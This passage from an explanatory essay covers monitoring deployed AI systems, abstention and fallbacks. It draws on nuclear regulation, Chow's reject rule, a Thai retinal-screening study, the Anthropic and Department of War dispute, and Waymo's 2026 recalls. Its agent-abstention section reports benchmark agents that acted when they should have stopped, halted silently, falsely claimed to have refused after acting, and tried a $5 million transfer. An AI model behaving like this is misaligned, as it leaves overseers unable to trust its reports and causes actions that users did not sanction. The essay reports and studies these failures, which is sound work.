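
But monitoring only the outputs can miss changes in the inputs. When the researchers changed the images themselves, for example by blurring or rotating them, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Changes in the outputs best indicated how much worse the predicted probabilities became, while changes in the internal numbers best indicated losses in AUC. Whether an alarm signalled harm therefore depended partly on how the researchers measured harm. Neither model had met the team's own quality standard on these X-rays,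 so the study is better evidence about monitors than about hospital use.

Kore and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real data. Their detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, but the AUC of a model that predicted 14 conditions hardly changed.

Ignoring changes in the inputs would still be a mistake. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes tests of 81 language models under 192 real shifts in prompts across time periods, user groups and regions. Even moderate shifts were associated with an average performance loss of 73%.

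The best response to an input alarm is to measure performance. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a person label the inputs that look least like the reference batch. In their experiments, labeling 0.1% to 1% of the inputs this way gave a good idea of the classifier's accuracy. Flehmig and colleagues propose a framework that would also show the operator what an agent is doing internally, so that the operator can distinguish a failure from a successful adaptation to something new. They have not tested it.

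### Checks on outcomes

The most direct monitor compares the system's outputs with the right answers, or labels, and raises an alarm when the error rate passes a limit. It has to wait for the labels, which often arrive late. The risk score for US veterans predicts events over 90 days, so nobody can finish checking December's scores until March. Some labels require a specialist's time, and others never arrive because few customers report a refund that was too generous. A useful alert can even look like a false alarm if it prompts doctors to treat a patient early and sepsis never develops.

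Averages can also hide harm during operation. In simulations by Kore and colleagues, a shift towards patients from one hospital site changed the overall scores by less than 3%, but scores for individual diseases were more likely to reveal the shift.

The shop also needs a rule for deciding when a run of errors is more than bad luck. A standard one is the cumulative sum,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k),

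where eₜ is the number of errors on day t and k is an allowance. Suppose an employee checks 50 refund proposals a day and normally finds one error. The shop sets k to 2 and raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. One day with six errors takes S to 4, and after four normal days it is back at zero. If there are four errors every day, S goes to 2, 4 and 6, so the alarm comes on the third day. A higher alarm level would mean fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

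Developers can get results sooner by having another model grade the outputs and using a few human labels to correct its estimate of the error rate. Suppose the grader finds errors in 3% of 10,000 replies. People check a random 200 of the 10,000 and find errors in 5%, where the grader found 2%. The corrected estimate is 3 + (5 − 2) = 6%, though with 200 human labels it could be about three percentage points too high or too low.

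*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a method of this kind on a question-answering model that began receiving questions it could not answer. The method significantly reduced the average time to an alarm, and more accurate graders gave tighter estimates.

### Assumptions that leave no trace in the input

A monitor that reads only the input has to give the same result for identical inputs. If a nurse and a worried 13-year-old type the same question about a drug's dose, the monitor cannot tell them apart.

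It also can't detect what people do with the output. Suppose a hospital buys a risk score to decide which patients to examine first, and later starts using it to decide which to send home. The records, the scores and the error rate could all stay the same, but each missed case would do far more harm.

Developers have to look for indirect signs of such changes. Usage logs can show that a tool for office work is busiest in the evening, or that sessions have become much longer, though either may have an innocent explanation. An auditor can ask people what they use the output for and watch them work, but an audit covers only a few users on a few days, when they know someone is watching. Incident reports can reveal uses that nobody thought of, but they depend on people noticing a problem and reporting it. The number of reports can therefore rise just because people are paying more attention, as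 probably happened at US nuclear plants after Millstone.

These methods also intrude on people's privacy. A full record of conversations is the best evidence of who is using a chatbot and why, but it may contain medical details, family quarrels and other people's names. Developers can keep less data. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a monitor, in a service with hundreds of millions of users, that works on structured descriptions of the queries instead of their text. But such a monitor can detect a change only if the descriptions have a field for it. If they record only topic and length, for example, it will not detect that many of the users are now children.

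### What practitioners lack

In April and May 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment. More than 200 people from government, companies and universities took part. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers.

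Participants lacked the basic materials for the monitors described above. They had no trusted standards for methods and tools, and they often did not know what to measure. They had too few good sets of correct answers, which outcome checks need. They also asked how to establish a performance baseline and how far a system could depart from it before someone should review it. A drift test needs a baseline to compare new data with.

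The widest range of gaps concerned people. Participants wanted to know who was using a system, such as children or doctors, because this changes what is at stake. Participants also knew little about what users intended, and some employees used AI services at work through personal accounts that their employer could not see. Pop-up surveys don't help much, because most people ignore them and unhappy people are the most likely to answer.

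The information that does exist is scattered. A model's developer may not know how customers use it unless those customers monitor that use and pass on what they learn. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent logs from being shared. Even in a log without names, the times and details of someone's activity can help identify them. Each incident database uses its own criteria, and companies have little incentive to contribute. Participants thought incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage.

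The NIST study collects concerns and is not a survey, so it doesn't show how common each gap is. The workshops also took place well before agents that work alone for days became widely available, and such agents produce much longer records to check. But some of the gaps have little to do with technology. For example, one participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

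## Refusing to operate outside the envelope

Before it can start up, a US nuclear plant needs a licence that includes technical specifications. These set operating limits, based on the safety analysis, and the actions staff must take if the plant goes outside them. Developers of AI systems can plan a fallback in the same way. They can also build in abstention, where the system gives no output or hands over to a person when a case lies outside what it can handle. Either measure helps only if stopping is safer than carrying on, which isn't always true.

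### Limits that come with a response

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, the strictest limits are safety limits. They apply to quantities, such as pressure, that operators must control to protect the physical barriers around radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operator must shut it down, notify the NRC, and record the cause and the steps taken to prevent a recurrence. The reactor may not restart until the NRC authorizes it.

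Automatic protection has to act before the reactor reaches its limit. Suppose the pressure limit is 100 units, the pressure rises another 4 units after a shutdown signal, and the gauge can read 1 unit too low. The shutdown must then trigger at a reading of 95 or less.

Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment and performance needed for safe operation, such as two working pumps. If a reactor does not meet one, the operator must shut it down or follow a remedy in the specifications, such as repairing a failed pump within 72 hours. The regulation also requires a limiting condition for any process variable or operating restriction that is a starting point in the analysis of accidents threatening those barriers. This turns an assumption in the safety analysis into a limit with a required response, as the "On exit" column does in the furniture shop's register.

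The response should be chosen in advance mainly because people are poorly placed to choose it on the day. A shutdown cost about $300,000 a day, according to the NRC's *Issue 59*, a review that followed a 1982 incident. An operator deciding on the spot would have to accept that definite loss to avoid an accident that probably would not have happened anyway. Staff who remembered earlier exceptions that ended well would find it even harder to shut down. Engineers who set the limit months earlier have time to do the calculations, and no immediate electricity sales depend on their answer.

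### When a shutdown needs the broken equipment

On 12 February 1982, Unit 1 of the McGuire nuclear plant in North Carolina lost the ability to inject water into the reactor at high pressure. Technical specifications require a fairly rapid shutdown when certain safety equipment fails. But as the NRC pointed out, shutting down can make the plant more likely to need the failed equipment, and some shutdowns require it.

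The NRC's analysts worked through an example in which a boiling water reactor has lost two high-pressure cooling systems that back each other up. The danger is that the plant also loses its main feedwater. They estimated the chance of this at 0.25% during a shutdown and 0.16% during a day at full power (0.58 losses a year, divided by 365). The risks are equal if the repair takes about 1.6 days, so staying at power is slightly safer for a one-day repair, but shutting down at once is slightly safer for a two-day repair.

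Even this result depends on how the analysts rounded a number. They divided 0.07 relevant feedwater problems a year by about 12 shutdowns a year to get 0.006 problems per shutdown, then rounded this up to 0.01. They also assumed that a quarter of these problems would cause a complete loss of feedwater. Without the rounding, the chance of a complete loss during a shutdown is 0.15%, and an immediate shutdown comes out marginally safer even for a one-day repair. The NRC acknowledged that the answer was very sensitive to the data and assumptions.

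By then a new rule allowed plant staff to depart from the technical specifications in an emergency. The NRC let them decide what counted as an emergency, because detailed guidance would have defeated the purpose of a rule for situations that nobody could anticipate. But it suggested that plant owners try to anticipate such cases and have their specifications changed beforehand, to avoid "crisis-type decisions". The NRC dropped the question from its generic issues programme in 2011. The regulation for fuel reprocessing plants already has a similar exception, under which an operator need not shut down the process if doing so would further reduce the safety margin.

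A fallback also depends on assumptions about its environment, and engineers have to check these as they would the assumptions behind normal operation. In Ariane 5, for example, the rule for shutting down one guidance unit depended on the other staying on.

### Chow's rule

A classifier can refuse individual cases and classify the rest. In 1957, C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the best rule for choosing which cases to refuse. He analysed the rule's consequences in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

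Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs d. Let p be the probability that the most likely answer is correct. Answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should answer only if

1 − p ≤ d, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − d.

If d = 0.1, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. For the furniture shop, d would be 0.1 if a wrong refund cost €40 and an employee's check cost €4. With only two possible answers, p is never below 0.5, so a classifier should never abstain if d is 0.5 or more.

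The threshold determines both coverage, the share of cases that the classifier answers, and the error rate among those answers. Suppose it gets 1,000 cases and is 99% sure of 600 of them, 95% sure of 200, 80% sure of 100 and 60% sure of the last 100. If these probabilities are accurate and d = 0.1, the results are:

| Answer if at least this sure | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
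|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 76 | 7.6% | 76 |
| 80% | 90% | 36 | 4.0% | 46 |
| 90% | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 36 |
| 99% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 46 |

Chow's threshold of 90% gives the lowest total loss. Raising it to 99% halves the error rate, but this prevents only ten errors and adds 200 abstentions, which together are as bad as 20 errors.

The rule works only if p is accurate. Developers check a model's confidence scores against test cases, so they have evidence of calibration only for conditions like those in the tests. If conditions change, the classifier might be right in only 70% of the 200 cases where it reports 95% confidence. Answering them all would produce 60 errors, while abstaining on them all would be only as bad as 20 errors. The classifier would still answer them all because its reported confidence is above 90%.

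A change in prevalence alone can cause this, as in the earlier example of a medical test for a disease that became rarer.

Chow's rule therefore suits difficult cases of a familiar kind. For unfamiliar cases, developers also need a check that doesn't rely on the model's confidence, such as a limit in the ODD or one of the imperfect detectors described earlier. They also need a realistic value for d, which is hard to estimate when the burden of an abstention falls on someone else.

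### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known account of that drawback. It reports a study of a Google system at 11 clinics in Thailand between November 2018 and August 2019. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if not treated in time. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and, before the system was introduced, sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The system could give a result while the patient was still at the clinic.

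In the first six months of use, it also rejected 21% of 1,838 images, which it classified as too poor to grade. Many of the rejected images were slightly blurred or had dark areas, often because of the lighting. Pupils open wider in the dark, which makes it easier to photograph the retina, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken.

Under the study's rules, a patient whose image the system rejected had to see an eye specialist at another site. For some, this meant a long journey and time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images in which they could see no sign of disease, and they spent time retaking images. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared it would cause needless hardship.

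A strict quality threshold made sense to the developers as a precaution against missing disease in a bad picture, but it protected patients only if they completed the referral that followed. A patient who couldn't afford the journey, or who decided not to take part, might get no diagnosis.

As an alternative to a lower threshold, the clinics could have darkened more rooms, which would have brought conditions back inside the envelope. The research team instead changed the fallback so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. This took a few minutes of a specialist's time and could save the patient a journey.

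Later results from Thailand were better. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues' *Real-time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme* (2022) reported on 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who graded the images, with nearly the same specificity. Still, 31.5% of patients received a referral for signs of disease, poor eyesight or an image the system could not grade.

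### Halting, asking and handing over

When the Thai system rejected a photograph, the patient was medically no worse off, because the system had not yet done anything. An agent may have to stop after it has changed something. It can halt, ask a person what to do, or hand over the task, but each of these can be unsafe partway through.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Stopping at that point leaves the traveller with no flight. Stopping is similarly unsafe halfway through any linked change, such as taking money out of one account and paying it into another. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent check the whole sequence before it does anything irreversible. In this case, the agent could reserve a seat on the new flight before cancelling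 the old one.

Asking a person what to do works if they are reachable, have the authority to decide and answer in time. If an agent is booking travel and the traveller is asleep, someone else may take the last seat while the agent waits. Each question therefore needs a deadline and a safe default action. If an agent asks too often, people start to approve its requests without reading them.

A handoff makes a person responsible for a task they may not have been following. Hsu and colleagues propose tiers of autonomy for banks in which this happens at T3, where the agent handles the whole task and calls for help when it is uncertain. They write that the handoff "is where the risk resides". At T4 there is nobody to call in time, so the system has to enter a safe state that its developers have defined and tested, and a person finds out afterwards.

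A traveller who receives only the message "I could not complete your request" will not know that the original flight is gone. A useful handover lists what the agent has done, what remains and how long the person has to act. The agent must also stop working on the task, or it and the traveller may both buy a ticket. Even a tested safe state can be unsafe in some surroundings, as when robotaxis have stopped in traffic.

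Developers can enforce some of these choices outside the model. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint before each tool call. The checkpoint blocks the call if the instructions are incomplete, a fact needs verification or the agent lacks authority. The agent then asks for clarification, makes a limited check or hands the task over. A checkpoint like this would help the traveller only if it came before the cancellation.

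### How often models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 language models on questions they should not have answered directly, such as those with false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length, which helps them solve difficult problems, reduced abstention by 24% on average.

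Liu and colleagues extended this kind of test to agents in July 2026, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction, a conflicting record or a broken tool, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

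The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those where they should have abstained. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted. They were no more careful about tasks that would change something than about tasks that only required a report.

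In the tasks that called for abstention, the agents' behaviour fell into four groups:

| Behaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Went ahead without refusing | 19.7% |
| Held back but did not say so | 17.8% |
| Acted, then said that it had refused | 2.6% |

The silent halts did no direct harm in the simulation, but in a real office nobody would know the task was unfinished. The smallest group is the most dangerous, because the agent falsely claims to have done nothing. In one extreme case in the study, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

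Better detection alone would not solve the problem. When the difficulty emerged only after the agent had started using its tools, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign and the model had continued anyway.

Half of the benchmark's tasks call for abstention, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary work. If only 2% of real tasks called for it, there would be 20 such tasks in every 1,000. An agent with the average scores would mishandle about 8 of them and would also fail on about 190 ordinary tasks. A developer who looked only at overall success would barely notice the 8, although they could include the most serious mistakes.

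In the study, each model attempted each task only once. Software generated all of the tasks, but three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each of them rated at least 94% as well designed. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones tested. Abstention improved by 13 percentage points across the generations of Claude tested and by 22 across those of Gemini. But the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining, so developers who want restraint have to measure it separately.

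### Refusal by contract

A supplier can also refuse a use before anyone attempts it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

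Anthropic's argument about weapons concerned the operating envelope. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, and offered joint research to make the systems more reliable. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance rested mainly on democratic values, so better test results would not remove it.

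The department objected to a private company having a say in military operations. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operational decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions, but only if officials called in real time to request them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

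The department's concern resembles the one about McGuire, because a refusal during an operation could do more harm than the use it prevents. Phoning for permission is also a poor fallback when soldiers have seconds to decide. Anthropic's best answer is that it had set the limits in advance, and the department could therefore plan around them. Amodei also wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and promised to keep the models available during any move to another supplier.

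The Northern District of California found that the two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Anthropic also trains other restrictions into its models, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that these have stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The California ruling describes one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version for national security work.

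A contractual limit of this kind has no runtime monitor, so it works only if the customer checks its own compliance. There was also no independent body to decide Claude's limits. A nuclear operator proposes its technical specifications, but the NRC decides what goes into the licence. The court cases concerned procurement law and constitutional rights, and did not settle whether the model could control a weapon reliably.

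On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The California court held on 27 August that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under a different law. The court concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, and because a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

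That decision was 2–1, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling puts US firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had been preparing to move all of its classified AI work to other suppliers by that month.

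## Robotaxis: what happened where the limits were stated

A state regulator enforces the limits on Waymo's robotaxis in California, unlike Anthropic's limits on Claude, which are contractual. Alphabet's Waymo has a written operational design domain (ODD) and a fallback for when a car leaves it, and the state can shrink the domain. Waymo's cars still had repeated trouble with floods, road closures and police directions in 2026, and in November the state removed freeways from the domain.

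### A permit with wide limits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for driverless cars. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to identify the ODD and certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also list the conditions in which the cars cannot drive reliably, such as certain weather or road features, and describe how a car reacts when it encounters one. For example, the car might hand over to a remote driver or move a safe distance from the traffic lanes.

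A company that applies for a first permit for ordinary cars must have driven at least 50,000 test miles across the intended domain. A condition that a car encounters on average once in 100,000 miles has only about a 39% chance of occurring in that distance. The company needs the DMV's approval before it adds a type of road or an area, or removes a listed restriction.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) contains the wording the DMV most recently approved, in November 2025. The domain covers every type of roadway, including freeways, city streets and rural roads, at all speed limits and all hours. For weather, it includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions" and excludes only driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. In 2018, when California first let Waymo test without anyone at the wheel, the company wrote only that its cars could handle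 "fog and light rain", according to Gizmodo.

The statement does not mention floods or construction. But Waymo may impose further limits on some or all of its cars at any time, for instance in certain weather or around certain road features. A car that encounters conditions outside the limits in force at the time should be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means a safe stop. Since Waymo can change these limits from day to day, the permit alone does not show whether a particular storm was within them.

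On 14 August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's other robotaxi regulator, approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The accompanying ODD statement had the same wording on roads and weather as in March 2025. Before the approval, Waymo had recalled its cars over both flooding and freeway construction.

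### Floods and closed ramps in the spring

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas, slowed down and drove into the water. The defect was that on faster roads the software could detect water too deep to cross and slow the car without stopping it, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls. A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a safety defect. The company usually corrects the defect with a software update while the cars stay in service.

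On 1 May, Waymo reported a recall of 3,791 vehicles. While Waymo worked on the software, its interim remedy was tighter weather limits and updated maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Transport Topics (2026) adds that Waymo limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur.

The construction-zone problems began a little earlier, on 11 April in Phoenix, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway roadworks, according to CBT News' *Waymo Recalls Nearly 3,900 Robotaxis After Vehicles Entered Active Construction Zones*. After further incidents in California on 18 May, Waymo stopped using freeways, a restriction it described as voluntary.

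In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software could fail to detect closure signs or give too much weight to avoiding other hazards (Quartz, 2026). From 16 June it updated the software to recognize when a car was in a freeway construction zone and to avoid entering one, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that the cars began returning to freeways in late July.

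### The November restriction

In the second week of November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a Highway Patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, holding traffic back so that people can clear debris or work on the road ahead.

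Effective 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called these operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The order covers both driverless testing and the public service, but Waymo planned to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

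The restriction became public on 17 November, and Waymo said the same day that it had paused freeway driving in its other markets too. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The next morning heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that water was spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street, where a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open to traffic. Several other cars also caused jams. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. It had tracked the storm and already reduced the number of cars on the road, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). On 22 November San Francisco's mayor announced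 that the company had agreed to pause service again from the following day, this time ahead of the heavy rain and very high tides.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic, because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet. Waymo had reportedly already sent out an update for the hand signals. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counted 11 entries into closed lanes and reported on 28 November that there was still no final fix for that problem.

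### Exits, harmful stops and ordinary mistakes

A robotaxi with a written operational design domain can fail in three ways. It can leave the domain without detecting the exit. It can detect the exit and stop, but cause harm by stopping. Or it can drive badly in conditions the domain includes, which is a design error.

A recall from December 2025 is a clear case of bad driving inside the domain. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the fault to software releases between 20 August and 5 November 2025. School buses are a normal part of city streets, so nobody could reasonably argue that the cars had left their domain. The events of 2026 are harder to sort:

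| Event in 2026 | Classification that fits best | Competing classification |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road in San Antonio | Poor performance inside the domain | Exit detected, but the car did not stop |
| Closed freeway construction zones | Exit not detected, where the car missed the signs | Poor performance inside the domain |
| Traffic break on Interstate 280 | Poor performance inside the domain | Exit not detected |
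| Flooded streets in San Francisco | Exit detected, but the stop caused harm | Poor performance inside the domain |
| Junctions with police hand signals | Poor performance inside the domain | Exit not detected |

(The San Antonio row borrows California's wording for a car in Texas, so it shows only how the same limits would apply.)

Construction zones are the most disputed case. Waymo's domain covers roads "accessible for ride-hailing", which excludes closed lanes, so one view is that a car that misses the signs and drives into a closed lane has left the domain without detecting it. The other view is that the car made a mistake inside the domain, because closures are common on freeways and a company that asks for permission to use freeways is in effect claiming that its cars can recognize a closure. The second cause in the June recall, giving too much weight to another hazard, supports this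 view, because a car that did so may have detected the signs.

Under the DMV's rules, classifying a closed lane as either inside or outside the domain would be awkward for the company. If it is outside, the cars did something the company had to certify they could not do. If it is inside, they fell short of another required certification, that the system is designed to respond to road situations as traffic law requires.

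The choice of classification matters more for the remedy. A company that classifies the failure as an undetected exit will work on detecting signs and cones, as Waymo did in June. If the cars are bad at handling roadworks, the company also has to change how the cars weigh a closure against other hazards and test them on many more closures. The DMV's restriction works under either classification because it replaced a boundary that the software had to recognize from temporary signs with one it can look up on a map. A map still leaves some difficult cases, such as Hogan's question about what happens if a police detour sends a robotaxi onto a highway where it is not allowed to go.

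The dispute in San Francisco is about rain, because the permit includes "all rain" and an observer could say that a competent driver would have found a way round the water on Oak Street. The car was still right not to drive into the water, as the car in San Antonio did. If it had detected a condition it could not handle, a better water detector would not have helped the drivers stuck behind it. They needed the car to stop somewhere else or not to be there at all. On 23 November, Waymo kept its whole fleet off the road because of a forecast, although its permit allowed driving in that weather.

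A newer rule could help with floods that no forecast pinpoints. Since July 2026, companies have had to certify that they will direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of a message from an emergency official. The official becomes a kind of runtime monitor, who can report that conditions are outside the cars' stated limits when the cars have not detected it.

### What a crash average can show

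Waymo called the November recalls standard steps in its approach to safety. It pointed out that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and that its cars had driven on California highways for years before it began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that the company also regularly publishes comparisons in which its cars cause far fewer crashes than human drivers.

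If those comparisons are sound, they are a serious argument for keeping the cars on the road. A passenger who cannot take a robotaxi on the freeway may ride in a human-driven car instead and could be more likely to crash. But an average over all miles can hide a rare danger, as in Wiesbrock's example of the train.

Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles and robotaxis have one, or 75% fewer. Now suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a flood or a road closure, and that in those miles humans have 40 crashes per million while robotaxis have 400. Over 100 million miles, the robotaxis would have about 104 crashes and the humans about 400. The robotaxis would still have 74% fewer crashes overall, although they were ten times as dangerous as people in floods and closures. (These figures are invented.)

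The average also depends on which miles the company drives. Waymo withdraws its cars in bad storms, while many people keep driving, so a comparison that does not adjust for weather will favour the robotaxis. By November 2026, Waymo had offered public freeway rides for only a year, with a break of about two months, so freeway miles are probably a small part of the total.

Crash counts leave out cases where a car enters a closed lane without hitting anyone. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites the company as saying that nobody had reported a collision or injury related to the closed lanes. By the method used earlier for clean test records, 11 entries without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to about 24% per entry. The true risk may be far lower, because the cars are good at avoiding obstacles. But road workers behind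 a closure also rely on an assumption about their environment, that no traffic will come through, and they may stand where they never would beside an open lane.

### What the regulator added

Before November, Waymo had done much of what a careful operator should do. It had stopped using freeways, reported the defect and updated the software before returning, but its cars entered closed lanes again. A company can lift a voluntary restriction when its own engineers are satisfied, and those engineers have usually designed the fix. The DMV's restriction stays until Waymo convinces the department that its corrections work.

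The DMV could act quickly because its rules allow it to cut back a domain immediately when it finds an imminent hazard. Waymo could ask for a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days, but the request would not suspend the order. The rules also let the DMV restrict only part of a domain, such as one type of road, so it could remove freeways and leave the rest of the service running. That is easier to justify than a complete ban if the cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary streets.

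A state regulator's reach is limited, however. The order took effect on 11 November, but Waymo did not announce its pause in other states until the 17th, so cars may have kept using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin for several days. The DMV had approved the wide domain with no mention of construction or floods. It corrected the freeway part only after the incidents, as the NRC had done with station blackout.

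*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return. "Safely" could be defined as a maximum rate of driving into closures. If the cars encountered 300 varied closures, with a specialist aboard or on a test track, and entered none of them, the 3/n rule would put the entry rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. That may not be low enough, because at a rate of 1%, a fleet that encountered 100 closures a night would still drive into one a night on average.
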